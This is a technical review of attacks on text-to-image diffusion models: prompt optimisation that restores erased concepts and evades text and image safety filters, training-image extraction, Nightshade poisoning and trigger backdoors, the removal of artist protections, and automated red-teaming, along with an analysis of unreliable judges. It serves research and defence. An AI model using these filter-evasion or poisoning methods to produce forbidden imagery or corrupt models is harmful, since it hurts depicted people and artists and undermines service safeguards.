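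$$\min_{q^*}\; \mathbb{E}_{t,\varepsilon}\left[\left\|\varepsilon - \varepsilon_{\theta'}(z_t^{\text{target}}, q^*)\right\|_2^2\right]$$

This is the ordinary training loss of a diffusion model, which the developer minimises by changing the weights. The attacker keeps the weights fixed and minimises it by changing the prompt, just as an attacker of an image classifier changes the image.

Zhang and colleagues derive the objective by treating the generator as a classifier whose labels are prompts. A prompt that makes the noise in a picture easier to predict is a likelier description of it. Let $a$ be the average prediction error with $q^*$ and $b_j$ the error with another prompt $j$. If all prompts are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule makes $q^*$ most probable when $\sum_j e^{a-b_j}$ is smallest. Since the exponential function is convex,

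$$e^{a-b_j} \;\leq\; \tfrac{1}{2}e^{2a} + \tfrac{1}{2}e^{-2b_j}$$

The second term doesn't depend on $q^*$, so the attacker can lower this bound by reducing $a$, without having to choose which other prompts to compare.

The attack, called UnlearnDiffAtk, puts three to five new tokens in front of the original prompt and runs 40 rounds of PGD with a projection onto real tokens. It needs the protected model's weights. It does not need a second model, which reduced the average time per prompt from 35 to 26 minutes in the tests on harmful content.

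In tests of ESD models modified to erase Van Gogh's style, a style classifier ranked Van Gogh first for 2% of the unaltered prompts and 32% of the attacked ones. Van Gogh was among the classifier's top three styles for 16% of the unaltered prompts and 76% of the attacked ones. For erased objects, the attack raised ESD's failure rate from 14% to 60% for churches and from 2% to 24% for garbage trucks. Forget-Me-Not did much worse under attack, with failure rates between 96% and 100% for all four objects tested. The attacked rates include prompts that produced the erased style or object even without alteration.

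### Ring-A-Bell: a direction for a concept

*Ring-A-Bell! How Reliable are Concept Removal Methods for Diffusion Models?* (Hsu, Tsai and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that uses only a text encoder $f$, such as CLIP's, which the attacker can download separately. The attacker does not need the protected model's weights or outputs.

It begins with $N$ pairs of prompts that differ only in the concept, for example a violent scene and a peaceful version of the same scene. Subtracting the embeddings within each pair and averaging the differences gives a direction for the concept:

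$$\hat{c} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[f(q_i^{\text{with}}) - f(q_i^{\text{without}})\right]$$

The attacker adds this direction to the embedding of an ordinary prompt $q$, with strength $k$, and searches for real tokens whose embedding lies close to the result:

$$\min_{q^*}\; \left\|f(q^*) - \left(f(q) + k\,\hat{c}\right)\right\|^2$$

The search needs no gradient because it uses a genetic algorithm, which starts from 200 random prompts and recombines and mutates the best ones over 3,000 generations. Hsu and colleagues expected the attack to work because a protected model may have learned to avoid a concept's usual words while still responding to other text with a similar embedding.

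They tested 95 nudity prompts from I2P and made one picture for each. The table gives the share of pictures with nudity.

| Protection | Original prompts | Ring-A-Bell | Ring-A-Bell with output filter on |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 93.7% | 30.5% |
| ESD | 12.6% | 35.8% | 9.5% |
| SLD-Max | 2.1% | 42.1% | 7.4% |
| Negative prompt | 4.2% | 34.7% | 8.4% |
| Forget-Me-Not | 37.9% | 68.4% | 28.4% |

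Adding Stable Diffusion's output filter helped a great deal against nudity. The filter has no entry for violence and, as expected, did little against it. The success rate of attacks for violent images fell from 54% to 49% against ESD and from 19% to 18% against SLD-Max.

Hsu and colleagues also got forbidden pictures from commercial services, but they had to edit the prompts by hand. Midjourney, DALL·E 2 and the video company Runway's Gen-2 would have blocked nearly all the original nudity prompts, so the researchers changed an average of about 37 tokens per prompt for Midjourney and 45 for DALL·E 2. They report no success rate, so the result shows that these services could fail but not how often the attack worked.

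### MMA-Diffusion: attacking the text and the picture

Commercial services usually check the prompt as well as the picture. Yang, Gao and colleagues, in *MMA-Diffusion*, built one attack for each check. The text attack looks for a prompt whose embedding matches that of a forbidden description $q$ but which contains no word from a list $B$ of sensitive words:

$$\max_{q^*}\; \cos\left(f(q),\, f(q^*)\right) \quad \text{subject to} \quad q^* \text{ contains no word in } B$$

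The program starts from random tokens. In each round, it uses the gradient to rank every possible replacement at every position, tries a sample of the best ones, and keeps the prompt with the highest score. It excludes sensitive words from the candidates by setting their gradients to minus infinity.

Yang and colleagues used 1,000 target captions and the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.5 to attack that model, and 83% of their prompts produced at least one forbidden picture in four. The same prompts worked 74% of the time on SDXL, a later model with a different design, and 77% of the time on a model with the medium setting of safe guidance. They attribute the transfer to different text encoders learning similar representations from similar data.

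The picture attack applies when a user uploads a photograph for the generator to edit. It alters the photograph $x$ slightly so that the *edited* picture, with CLIP embedding $I$, gets past the output filter:

$$\min_{\|x'-x\|_2 \leq \epsilon}\; \sum_{i} \mathbf{1}\left[\cos(I, C_i) > T_i\right]\cos(I, C_i)$$

The sum includes only the stored vectors that the picture still triggers, so the attack uses none of its perturbation budget on the rest. Yang and colleagues solve this optimization problem with PGD, running the generator in each of 20 rounds. Of the prompt attacks, this part is closest to the older work because it changes continuous pixels within a budget to fool a classifier. For ethical reasons, Yang and colleagues tested it on AI-generated pictures of people from Midjourney's gallery instead of photographs of real people. For 89% of 60 altered images, at least one of four generated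 pictures was forbidden and got past Stable Diffusion's own filter. The rate was 85% when the image attack was combined with the text attack. The altered images fooled two other detectors, which the attack had not targeted, only 20% and 31% of the time.

*Mirage* (2026) criticises the picture attack for assuming that the attacker has inside information about the safety checker. It also notes that the text attack produces prompts with high perplexity, meaning that a language model would assign them very low probability. A prompt filter could use this to detect them.

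Yang and colleagues' success rate on commercial services depended heavily on how they counted attempts. They took 30 forbidden descriptions, wrote ten adversarial prompts for each, and counted a success if human judges accepted a picture from at least one of the ten. This gave success rates of 83% on Midjourney and 90% on Leonardo.Ai. But only 22% of the individual prompts for sexual content got past Midjourney's prompt filter, and 18% of those produced such a picture, so about 4% worked overall, compared with 38% on Leonardo.Ai.

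### Hidden or removed?

If changing the prompt brings back an erased concept, the concept can't have left the weights entirely. UnlearnDiffAtk gives good evidence of this because its changes to the prompt are so short. CLIP's vocabulary has about 49,000 tokens, so three tokens carry at most 47 bits of information. That is far too little to describe how Van Gogh painted, so the model must have supplied the style itself.

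Pham and colleagues tested the question on seven protection methods, including ESD, Forget-Me-Not, Selective Amnesia, safe guidance and the negative prompt. They let the attacker invent a new "word" by choosing its embedding $v$ freely:

$$\min_{v}\; \mathbb{E}_{t,\varepsilon}\left[\left\|\varepsilon - \varepsilon_{\theta'}(z_t, v)\right\|_2^2\right]$$

Here $z_t$ comes from example pictures of the erased concept. The loss is the same as in UnlearnDiffAtk, but $v$ doesn't have to match any real token. To attack safe guidance and the negative prompt, Pham and colleagues had to adapt the loss so that the invented word would cancel the guidance. The attacker needs access to the weights but isn't allowed to change them, and also needs knowledge of the protection method and some computing power.

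Averaged over the seven methods, the share of pictures in which a classifier recognised the erased object rose from 10% to 58%. For two erased celebrities, recognition rose from 8% to 67%. Fifty people rated, on a five-point scale, how well pictures matched an erased artistic style, and their average rating rose from 1.3 to 3.7.

The invented word might introduce the concept from the example pictures. To check this, Pham and colleagues trained two small diffusion models on handwritten digits and left one digit out of the second model's training data. The method worked much worse for the missing digit. Invented words learned on a model with the concept erased also produced the concept in the original Stable Diffusion. Pham and colleagues conclude that erasure acts as a kind of input filter, which disconnects a concept from its usual words but leaves it reachable through others.

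They also write that all seven methods "can be fully circumvented", but some of their own results don't support this. With Forget-Me-Not, recognition of churches and English springer spaniels stayed at 0% after the attack, and recognition of chain saws reached only 0.2%. The method may have erased those concepts, or the attack may have been too weak to find them, and we can't tell which from a failed attack.

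### How defences of 2026 score

Newer defences reportedly work much better against these attacks. In *DTVI*, Tan, Wang and Wang (2026) protect Stable Diffusion 1.5 partly by reversing Ring-A-Bell's calculation. They average the differences between the embeddings of unsafe and safe prompts, then move every incoming prompt's embedding away from the resulting direction. They also weaken unsafe features inside the noise predictor. They report that the defence removed an average of 94.4% of the unsafe pictures that the undefended model produced in tests of sexual content, and 88.6% across I2P's seven categories.

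*ForceForget* (Han and Li, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to erase concepts from a diffusion model. The model generates images from unsafe prompts and is rewarded when a classifier rates them safe and they still match a cleaned-up caption. Han and Li report that this method resists the Prompting4Debugging, Ring-A-Bell and MMA-Diffusion attacks better than earlier erasure methods.

The tests of both defences used mostly ready-made prompts. Tan and colleagues took their Ring-A-Bell, MMA-Diffusion and Prompting4Debugging prompts from public datasets and reproduced only a fourth attack, SneakyPrompt, which searches by querying the generator. Han and Li used 1,557 prompts that had been released with the three attacks. Such prompts can show that a defence stops known attacks, but they were not optimised against the new defence. In the tests of classifier defences, figures obtained this way often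 fell sharply under adaptive attacks. An equivalent test here would run UnlearnDiffAtk on the defended model. DTVI changes the embedding mostly through projections and subtractions, which an attacker could include in the gradient calculation, so the 94.4% is best read as an upper limit on its protection against prompts of this kind.

### Open models, known weights and automatic judges

Most of these experiments used versions of Stable Diffusion whose unprotected weights anyone could download. Someone who wanted forbidden pictures did not need to break ESD, because the original model would generate them. Prompting4Debugging requires the attacker to have that original model, so Chin and colleagues present it as a tool for developers. The white-box results are more useful for testing whether a protection works than for predicting what attackers will do.

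Transfer is the more relevant measure for hosted services. Chin and colleagues took prompts that had broken all four of their protected models and tried them on other image generators. The prompts worked 56% of the time on SDXL, 31% on Midjourney and 9% on DALL·E 3, which refused some of them and removed the nudity from most of the other pictures. These rates are for the services as they were in early 2024 and apply only to the most successful prompts.

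The success rates are also hard to compare. All three rows below concern nudity prompts from I2P, but each study chose its prompts and counted successes differently.

| Attack | Prompts | What counted as success | ESD | SLD-Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting4Debugging | Only those that the protected model had resisted | Nudity in any of three pictures, from either version of the attack | 67% | 53% |
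| UnlearnDiffAtk | 142 prompts | Nudity with the attack or with the unaltered prompt | 76% | 82% |
| Ring-A-Bell | 95 prompts with high nudity scores | Nudity in a single picture | 36% | 42% |

When Zhang and colleagues ran Prompting4Debugging under their own rules, it scored 77% against SLD-Max instead of 53%. Most of the gap between Prompting4Debugging and UnlearnDiffAtk in the table therefore comes from different ways of counting successes.

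Nearly all of these results rely on automatic detectors to classify pictures as unsafe, and different detectors give different results. Yang and colleagues ran about 1,000 human-written sexual prompts from I2P through Stable Diffusion 1.5 and scored the pictures with three detectors. The share of prompts that produced at least one unsafe picture out of four was 52%, 62% or 70%, depending on the detector.

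## Laboratory attacks on diffusion models through training data and input images

Prompt attacks aim to produce any picture of a forbidden subject, but in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023) tried to recover near-exact copies of specific images from a generator's training data. Such a copy can violate someone's privacy or copyright even if its subject is harmless. Other attacks plant altered pictures in the training data, or alter a photograph before anyone puts it into an image editor.

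### Getting training pictures back out

Nasr and colleagues attacked Stable Diffusion 1.4, whose 160 million training pictures are public.

1. They used CLIP embeddings to find the training pictures with the most near-duplicates.
2. They took the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated pictures and generated 500 images from each, 175 million in all.
3. They flagged a caption if at least ten of its 500 images were nearly identical. Different seeds normally give different pictures, so repetition suggests that the model has memorised something.
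4. They compared the flagged images with the training set.

In step 3, many images seemed to match only because they shared a grey background. Nasr and colleagues therefore cut each image into 16 tiles and compared two images by the tile that differed most. In step 4, they counted a generated image $a$ as a copy of a training picture $b$ if

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}(a_i - b_i)^2} \;\leq\; 0.15$$

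where $d$ is the number of pixel values, each between 0 and 1. For comparison, saving a picture as a JPEG at quality level 50 changes it by about 0.02 on this measure.

This rule gave 94 copies, and checking the 1,000 most likely candidates by eye raised the total to 109. More than half were photographs of a recognisable person, and most of the rest showed products, logos or posters.

Under the strict rule, only about one caption in 3,700 produced a copy, even though these were the captions most likely to work. Most of the copied pictures had at least 100 near-duplicates in the training set. When Nasr and colleagues tried the 10,000 most unusual training pictures, they recovered none. Imagen, a larger, non-public Google model, copied at a higher rate. It reproduced 23 of its 1,000 most duplicated training pictures and 3 of the 500 most unusual ones, each of which appeared only once in its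 training data.

In a milder attack, the attacker tries only to determine whether a given picture was in the training set. Nasr and colleagues trained small diffusion models and identified 71% of the training pictures while wrongly flagging 1% of other pictures. The attack worked better as the models improved, which suggests that better generators may leak more.

### Later extraction attacks

Removing duplicates before training reduces memorisation, according to the survey *Responsible Diffusion* (2025). But Webster (2023), in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, still extracted training images from newer systems (Stable Diffusion 2.0, DeepFloyd and Midjourney v4), some of whose developers had removed duplicates. Many of these images were "template" copies, which reproduce most of a training picture but vary some part of it. The attack also needed far less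 computation, because models given certain captions reproduce a memorised picture after a single denoising step.

Both attacks start from known captions, but the method in *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (Sharma and Martiniani, 2026) needs no captions, prompts or training data. Sharma and Martiniani added noise to a picture, used Stable Diffusion 1.4 to remove it, and repeated this 10,000 times. The picture usually kept changing, but sometimes it settled on one scene for hundreds or thousands of rounds. One run kept showing a living room with a yellow chair for more than 2,000 rounds. A reverse image search found the same room on shopping websites, where sellers had pasted different artworks onto its wall.

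All of Sharma and Martiniani's experiments took less than 1,000 hours on a single graphics processor. However, they don't report how many different training pictures they recovered, so their method's yield can't be compared with the 94 recovered earlier. They also ran it on the same 2022 version of Stable Diffusion. An attacker needs to control how much noise the program adds, which a service that accepts only prompts doesn't allow.

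Researchers still disagree about which pictures a model memorises and why. Nasr and colleagues found unusual pictures the easiest to identify as training data, while *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (2026) reports that models memorise typical ones more. *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* (2026) attributes memorisation largely to the text embedding. *MMDT* (2025), a set of safety tests for image generators, found that models memorise concepts more strongly than exact pixels. For example, six open models tended to reproduce the Getty Images watermark, while the DALL·E models did not.

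The privacy risk may be greater for personalised models. People make these by training an open generator further on a few of their own pictures, and they often share the resulting models online. *Leveraging Model Guidance to Extract Training Data from Personalized Diffusion Models* (2024) describes a method for recovering those pictures from the shared weights.

### Nightshade: teaching a model the wrong concept

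Poisoning means planting harmful examples in a model's training data. Attacks aimed at a classifier's overall accuracy can require control of 20% of the data, which would be impractical against a generator trained on billions of pictures. But *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) points out that only a tiny part of the data concerns any one subject. In a common training set of 600 million pictures, about 0.1% of the captions mention "dog".

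The simplest attack is to post pictures of cats with captions about dogs. With 1,000 such pairs, Shan and colleagues made existing generators draw the wrong thing more than 90% of the time. However, a filter that checked whether captions matched their pictures caught 89% of the false pairs.

Nightshade gets round this by using real photographs of dogs with their real captions. For each photograph $x$, the program asks an open generator for a photo of a cat, $x^a$. It then looks for a small change $\delta$ that makes the two pictures look alike to the generator's image encoder $F$:

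$$\min_{\delta}\; \left\|F(x+\delta) - F(x^a)\right\|_2^2 + \alpha \cdot \max\left(\|\delta\|_{\text{LPIPS}} - p,\; 0\right)$$

The second term penalises changes above a budget $p$, measured with LPIPS, an estimate of how different two pictures look to people. A person still sees a dog with a correct caption, but a model in training gets the word "dog" together with the features of a cat. A few altered pictures have a large effect because the generated cats are all typical cats, so the altered pictures pull the model in the same direction. Ordinary dog photographs vary a great deal and pull it in different directions.

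Shan and colleagues trained one generator from scratch on a million captioned pictures and further trained three existing ones, including SDXL, on 100,000 new pictures each. With 50 altered pictures in the data, 70–80% of the images generated for the poisoned concept showed something else. The rate was over 84% with 200 altered pictures and under 8% for unpoisoned models.

The damage also spread to related words, so users couldn't avoid it by asking for a "puppy" instead of a "dog". With 200 altered pictures, SDXL failed 94% of the time on the most closely related concepts and 5% on unrelated ones. Poisoning 250 concepts at once, with 100 pictures each, made SDXL noticeably worse at everything. The caption filter that had caught the simple attack lowered Nightshade's success rate by less than four percentage points.

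These numbers are small partly because there was little clean data to offset the altered pictures. For the generator trained from scratch, the attacker needed about 2% as many altered pictures as there were clean ones related to the concept. If that ratio held for the set of 600 million, poisoning "dog" would take at least 12,000 pictures. That is more than one artist posting a portfolio would supply, though a coordinated group of artists might manage it.

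Shan and colleagues released Nightshade as a free program for artists. They hope the risk of poisoning will discourage companies from collecting pictures whose owners have opted out.

### Backdoors

Nightshade corrupts everyday prompts, whereas a backdoor has no visible effect until a prompt contains the attacker's chosen trigger, such as a rare character. An attacker can put the backdoor in the text encoder by training it to map any prompt containing the trigger to the embedding of a different prompt, which the rest of the generator then draws as usual. The attacker can also train the denoiser to move towards a chosen picture whenever the trigger is present. According to Shan and colleagues, earlier backdoor attacks on diffusion models required the attacker to change the denoising steps or the training loss, and one also required poisoning half of the training set. It is therefore more realistic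 to expect an attacker to publish a tampered model for others to download than to post pictures and hope that a company collects them. Ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal a backdoor, because a tester would have to guess the trigger.

### Altering a photograph to protect it

People can also make adversarial examples to protect themselves. *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing* (Salman, Khaddaj and colleagues, 2023) presents PhotoGuard, a tool that alters a photograph before its owner posts it. The alteration is meant to stop strangers who download the photograph from using a diffusion model to put the person in a false scene.

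An editor based on Stable Diffusion first uses an encoder $\mathcal{E}$ to compress the photograph $x$ into a latent. PhotoGuard's encoder attack looks for the change

$$\delta = \arg\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \leq \epsilon}\; \left\|\mathcal{E}(x+\delta) - z_{\text{targ}}\right\|_2^2$$

where $z_{\text{targ}}$ can be the latent of a plain grey picture. PhotoGuard solves this with 200 steps of PGD and a perturbation budget of 16/255. The editor then works from something close to a grey rectangle, so its output has little to do with the photograph. A second version, the diffusion attack, aims to make the *finished* edit grey. It is more effective but needs much more memory, because the gradient has to pass through the denoising steps.

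Salman and colleagues compared 60 edits of protected photographs with edits of the originals, using a similarity score that is 1 for identical pictures. The average was 0.58 for the encoder attack, 0.50 for the diffusion attack, and 0.75 for random noise of the same strength. For each photograph, they chose a seed that gave a realistic edit of the original and used the same seed on the protected version. The test therefore doesn't show how often someone would succeed by trying many seeds.

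*Glaze* (2023) describes a similar tool for artists. People can copy an artist's style by training an open generator further on a few of that artist's pictures. Glaze alters the pictures so that a model detects a different style in them, while a person sees almost no change. For example, the model might process a realistic charcoal portrait as an abstract one. Mist, another such tool, also targets the encoder. Anti-DreamBooth makes it harder for the denoiser to predict the noise in the protected pictures.

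### How well the protection lasts

Salman and colleagues warned that cropping or filtering a photograph might remove PhotoGuard's protection. Two months later, *JPEG Compressed Images Can Bypass Protections Against AI Editing* (2023) showed that saving a protected photograph as a JPEG at a quality somewhere between 95% and 85% let the AI editor work normally again.

Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, ran a larger test of Glaze, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth. They protected 18 pictures by each of ten artists, five historical and five contemporary, and used them to train Stable Diffusion 2.1 to copy each style, once with the protection intact and once after applying each of four removal methods. Five online workers then compared each result with a picture from a model trained on the unprotected art. The score was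 how often they preferred the picture from the model trained on protected art, so 50% meant the protection had no effect and a score near 0% meant it had worked.

The best removal method, noisy upscaling, adds random noise to a protected picture and runs it through an ordinary program for enlarging images. Its median score was above 40% for each of the three tools. Glaze scored about 30% even when nobody tried to remove it, although its designers' results implied at most 10%. Hönig and colleagues think the difference came from small changes in the training script, which artists cannot control.

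They also picked the best result from the four removal methods for each picture, and this beat the comparison picture for every tool. That result is less impressive than it sounds because it compares the best of four attempts with a single attempt.

The study has two other weaknesses. The judges were not artists, because most of the artists whom Hönig and colleagues approached did not want to take part. The protection also worked much better for some artists than for others. Glaze's designers had suggested that it would work better for lesser-known artists. Shan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS*, had found that an earlier removal method did little against the protected work of artists who were not already famous. In this study, however, lesser-known artists were not better protected. Noisy upscaling scored 43.5% for the contemporary artists and 42.2%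 for the historical ones.

Removal has since become easier. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) reports that general-purpose image models can strip these perturbations when a user asks them to, and that this worked better than purpose-built attacks across six protection schemes.

### The artist has to move first

Adversarial examples fool nearly every ordinary classifier but protect artists poorly, because the artist has to act first. An attacker can adjust an image until it fools a finished classifier. An artist who uses Glaze makes the same kind of image but has to publish it before knowing how others will try to remove the protection. Anyone who wants to train on the image can save a copy, which the artist can't change, and try every existing removal method or wait for a better one.

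The makers of Glaze accept much of this. They say on their website that the tool is "not a permanent solution" and that future methods may expose art protected today. In their reply to Hönig and colleagues, they confirmed that noisy upscaling had a significant effect on the first version of Glaze and some effect on version 2.0. They also argued that the upscaling often damages the picture, especially faces and textured art, and so destroys some of the style the copyist wants. They released version 2.1 with more resistance to the attack.

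Their main disagreement is about whether imperfect protection is worth having. Hönig and colleagues think it can leave artists worse off by persuading them to post work they would otherwise keep private. Glaze's makers compare their tool to virus scanners and spam filters, which are useful even though attackers sometimes evade them, and expect artists to treat their pictures again after each update. The comparison is only partly fair, because an updated virus scanner protects the whole computer, while an updated Glaze does nothing for copies that other people have already saved. Glaze may still help against copyists who don't bother to remove the protection, but its 30% score suggests that even this benefit is unreliable.

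Anyone can download these tools, so Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025), in *LightShed*, used them to make protected pictures. They then trained a model to recognise the patterns that the tools add, and used it to remove those patterns from other pictures. LightShed detected 99.98% of Nightshade pictures and wrongly flagged no clean ones. Nightshade's designers had argued that detection would not defeat their purpose, because a company that discards poisoned pictures is not training on them. But LightShed also cleans the pictures, so a company could train on them anyway.

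PhotoGuard is also hard to use against commercial editors, because computing the perturbation requires the editor's weights. *Mirage* found that such perturbations don't work against commercial editors available only through an online service. It proposes altering the photograph so that the editor's safety filter mistakes it for forbidden content and blocks the edit. Salman and colleagues had suggested that developers themselves offer a protection service and train each new model to respond to the old perturbations. This would amount to a deliberate backdoor that benefits the people in the photographs, but it would require the developers' cooperation. The trade news site 80 Level notes that developers have shown little interest even in saying whether Glaze and Nightshade affect their commercial models.

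## Automated black-box tests of image generators, and how success is scored

A black-box attacker has to find working prompts by trial and error. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *DREAM*, describe most automated versions of this search as one loop:

1. Take a starting prompt.
2. Send it to the generator and score the result.
3. Stop if the score passes a threshold or the attempts run out. Otherwise change the prompt and return to step 2.

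The score, or reward, guides the search as the gradient does in a white-box attack. A detector usually computes the score, so the search finds pictures that score highly on that detector, but people may not agree that those pictures break the rules.

### Rewording prompts

SneakyPrompt, from 2023, starts with an explicit request and replaces the words most likely to trigger a filter. A small network proposes substitute tokens and is trained by reinforcement learning. Its reward is the CLIP similarity between the generated image and the original request, or a negative value if a filter blocks the attempt.

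FLIRT, also from 2023, uses a language model to write the prompts, without changing the model's weights. The model receives a short list of example prompts and writes another like them. If a detector flags the resulting picture as unsafe, the new prompt joins the list and influences later ones. In FLIRT's basic form, the reward is only the picture's harmfulness score, so the prompts can become openly harmful and easy to filter.

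### Training a language model to write the prompts

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AutoPrompt*, train a language model to add an ending of up to 15 tokens to a harmless prompt. With $G(q)$ for the picture made from the full prompt $q$, $u$ for an unsafe example picture and $W$ for a list of forbidden words, the search maximises

$$\text{sim}(G(q), u) + \frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{w \in W}\text{sim}(G(q), w) - \lambda\,\ell_{\text{per}}$$

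Here sim is CLIP similarity, and $\ell_{\text{per}}$ is large when a second language model assigns the ending a low probability, which discourages gibberish. The program builds the ending one token at a time, keeping the four best versions at each step. It then trains the language model on the endings that worked, so that the model can write endings for new prompts without a search.

The method also penalises forbidden words in the prompt. Without this penalty, a word filter blocked 87% of the prompts instead of 2%. The full method produced nudity for 61.5% of test prompts against the concept-erasure method ESD and 30.5% against AdvUnlearn, a newer defence. Some of this success came from a phrase that Liu and colleagues wrote by hand and added to every prompt before the search. That phrase alone succeeded 32% of the time against ESD and 19.5% against AdvUnlearn.

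Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *GenBreak*, use reinforcement learning to train a small language model. If $T$ is the picture's average harmfulness score from up to three detectors, the reward is

$$\lambda_1 T + \lambda_2 T \cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{passes the filters}] + \lambda_3 T \cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{no listed word}] + \text{diversity terms}$$

A prompt that gets a harmless picture past the filters receives almost no reward, because $T$ multiplies the bonus for passing. The diversity terms raise the reward for prompts and pictures that differ from recent ones.

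This training needs a score for every picture, including those a filter blocks, but commercial services don't show blocked pictures. Wang and colleagues therefore trained against Stable Diffusion with added filters and tried the resulting prompts on three commercial services. They report success rates of 70% on Leonardo.Ai, 47% on Stability AI's service and 30% on fal.ai, for 100 nudity prompts with one attempt each. The same detectors supplied the training reward and determined which pictures counted as successes.

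DREAM trains a language model $p_\theta$ to produce a whole distribution of attack prompts. Li and colleagues object that a search which starts again with every prompt can repeat old failures and return many near-copies. Their objective is

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{q \sim p_\theta}\left[E_{\text{align}}(q) + \lambda E_{\text{div}}(q) + \tfrac{1}{\beta}\log p_\theta(q)\right]$$

The first term is low when the image matches a written description of the forbidden content. The second is the average similarity between pairs of prompts. The third keeps the model from putting all its probability on a few prompts.

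Computing the exact gradient through the language model and the image generator would take over two terabytes of memory for a batch of 32 pictures. DREAM instead estimates the gradient by applying opposite random shifts to the language model's weights. Ilyas and colleagues estimated gradients for classifiers in the same way, but shifted a picture's pixels. *JANUS* (2026) also optimises a distribution of prompts, but it replaces the large language model with a small mixing policy.

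### Harmless-looking prompts

These methods imitate someone who wants a forbidden picture. *ART* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) instead looks for harmless-looking prompts that could give an ordinary user an unsafe picture. Participants in Google's Adversarial Nibbler challenge had searched for such prompts by hand. ART uses no reward. The researchers collected prompts from a public gallery that text detectors had passed but whose pictures image detectors flagged. They used these to train one model to look at a picture and suggest changes to the prompt, and another to make the changes. The two models start from a request for a picture of a cat and work through 50 rounds.

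For each prompt that passed four text detectors, the designers then made five pictures and counted a success if any of six image detectors flagged at least one of them. ART succeeded with 56% of its prompts on Stable Diffusion 1.5. By the same rule, ordinary photo captions succeeded 6% of the time, a useful baseline that most studies lack. The designers attribute these caption successes mainly to oversensitive detectors.

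Ma, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Red Teaming for Implicit Vulnerabilities of Text-to-Image Models*, also search for such prompts, with a method called AdvPIE. A judge model scores the harmfulness of the picture and of the prompt from −1 to 1, and the reward is

$$s = 0.8\, s_{\text{picture}} - 0.2\, s_{\text{prompt}}$$

Every token in the prompt receives this score. The program averages each token's scores over all the prompts containing it, and makes tokens with high averages more likely in later prompts. Ma and colleagues started from 30 harmless prompts in each of 11 categories and ran 20 rounds. An attack succeeded if the prompt passed OpenAI's text moderation and a judge flagged at least one of three pictures. Three people also rated individual pairs of prompts and pictures. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, the success rate depended heavily on the judge.

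| Judge | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 58% |
| LLaVA Guard | 45% |
| Google SafeSearch | 1.7% |
| At least one of three people | 36.5% |
| At least two of three people | 12% |
| All three people | 3% |

The highest rate comes from Gemma 3, the same model that guided the search. SafeSearch covers only a few kinds of content, mainly adult and violent, so its low rate partly reflects a narrower definition of harm.

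### Checking the judges against people

*RISE* (Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues, 2026) compared automatic judges with human labels on pictures from current commercial generators. The team works for White Circle, an AI security company, and labelled about 1,300 pictures itself. Labellers rated each picture as "no or weak violation", "borderline" or "explicit violation", and only explicit violations counted as successes. They agreed moderately well on nudity, with a Fleiss' kappa between 0.46 and 0.57 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement). Agreement on hate, violence, self-injury and suicide was lower, at 0.24 to 0.38.

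Their own judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general Google model that can read images, which they gave a written definition of each violation. They revised the definitions when they found false alarms in pilot runs, and froze them before the reported comparisons. An image counted as flagged if Gemini scored it 0.7 or more out of 1.

The table gives precision and recall for detecting nudity. Precision is the share of flagged pictures that people confirmed as violations, and recall is the share of confirmed violations that the judge flagged. NudeNet is a nudity detector that many earlier studies used, and InternVL2 is a general-purpose model that takes pictures and text as input.

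| Generator | Gemini | InternVL2 | NudeNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 0.67 / 0.70 | 0.35 / 0.79 | 0.67 / 0.08 |
| Nano Banana 2 (Google) | 0.56 / 0.91 | 0.29 / 0.95 | 0.17 / 0.05 |
| GPT-Image-2 (OpenAI) | 0.68 / 0.71 | 0.33 / 0.95 | 0.71 / 0.24 |
| Nano Banana Pro 1 (Google) | 0.51 / 0.73 | 0.19 / 0.88 | 0.60 / 0.12 |

NudeNet found only 5–24% of violations, although the paper's text gives a range of 4–8% for well-defended generators. InternVL2 caught most violations, but at least 65% of the pictures it flagged were false alarms. Even Gemini was wrong about a third to a half of the pictures it flagged, so Kharlapenko and colleagues used it to guide the search and had people confirm the main results.

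Suppose a study uses a judge with the last InternVL2 result in the table, a precision of 0.19 and a recall of 0.88, and reports that 30% of its pictures were violations. Multiplying by precision removes the false alarms, and dividing by recall adds back the misses:

$$0.30 \times \frac{0.19}{0.88} \approx 0.065$$

If both numbers hold for the new pictures, the true rate would be about 6.5%. Precision often doesn't hold, because it depends on how common violations are. The labelled set for Nano Banana Pro 1 had 26 violations among 164 pictures, and Kharlapenko and colleagues deliberately included extra pictures with high Gemini scores. It follows from these numbers that InternVL2 flagged about 71% of the clean pictures. If it did the same in another study, it would report at least 71% success even with no violations. A reported rate of 30% would therefore mean that the new pictures were different,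 and finding the true rate would require labelling a sample of them.

A bad judge does more damage when it also supplies the reward, because the search then learns to exploit the judge's mistakes. Kharlapenko and colleagues ran three earlier methods with their usual judges, then rescored the same outputs with Gemini.

| Method | Usual judge | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Curiosity-driven red teaming | 100% | 0% |
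| FGPI | 73% of prompts | 6.7% of prompts |
| RPG-RT, on DALL·E 3 | 52% of prompts | 0.3% of pictures |

*Red-Teaming Text-to-Image Systems by Rule-based Preference Modeling* (2025) introduced RPG-RT, which adapts a language model to each target. Its drop looks larger than it is because the 0.3% is a share of requests, while the other figure is a share of prompts. The 0.3% is three pictures out of 990 requests, made from 33 prompts. Those three pictures came from one to three prompts, so the comparable figure is between 3% and 9% of prompts.

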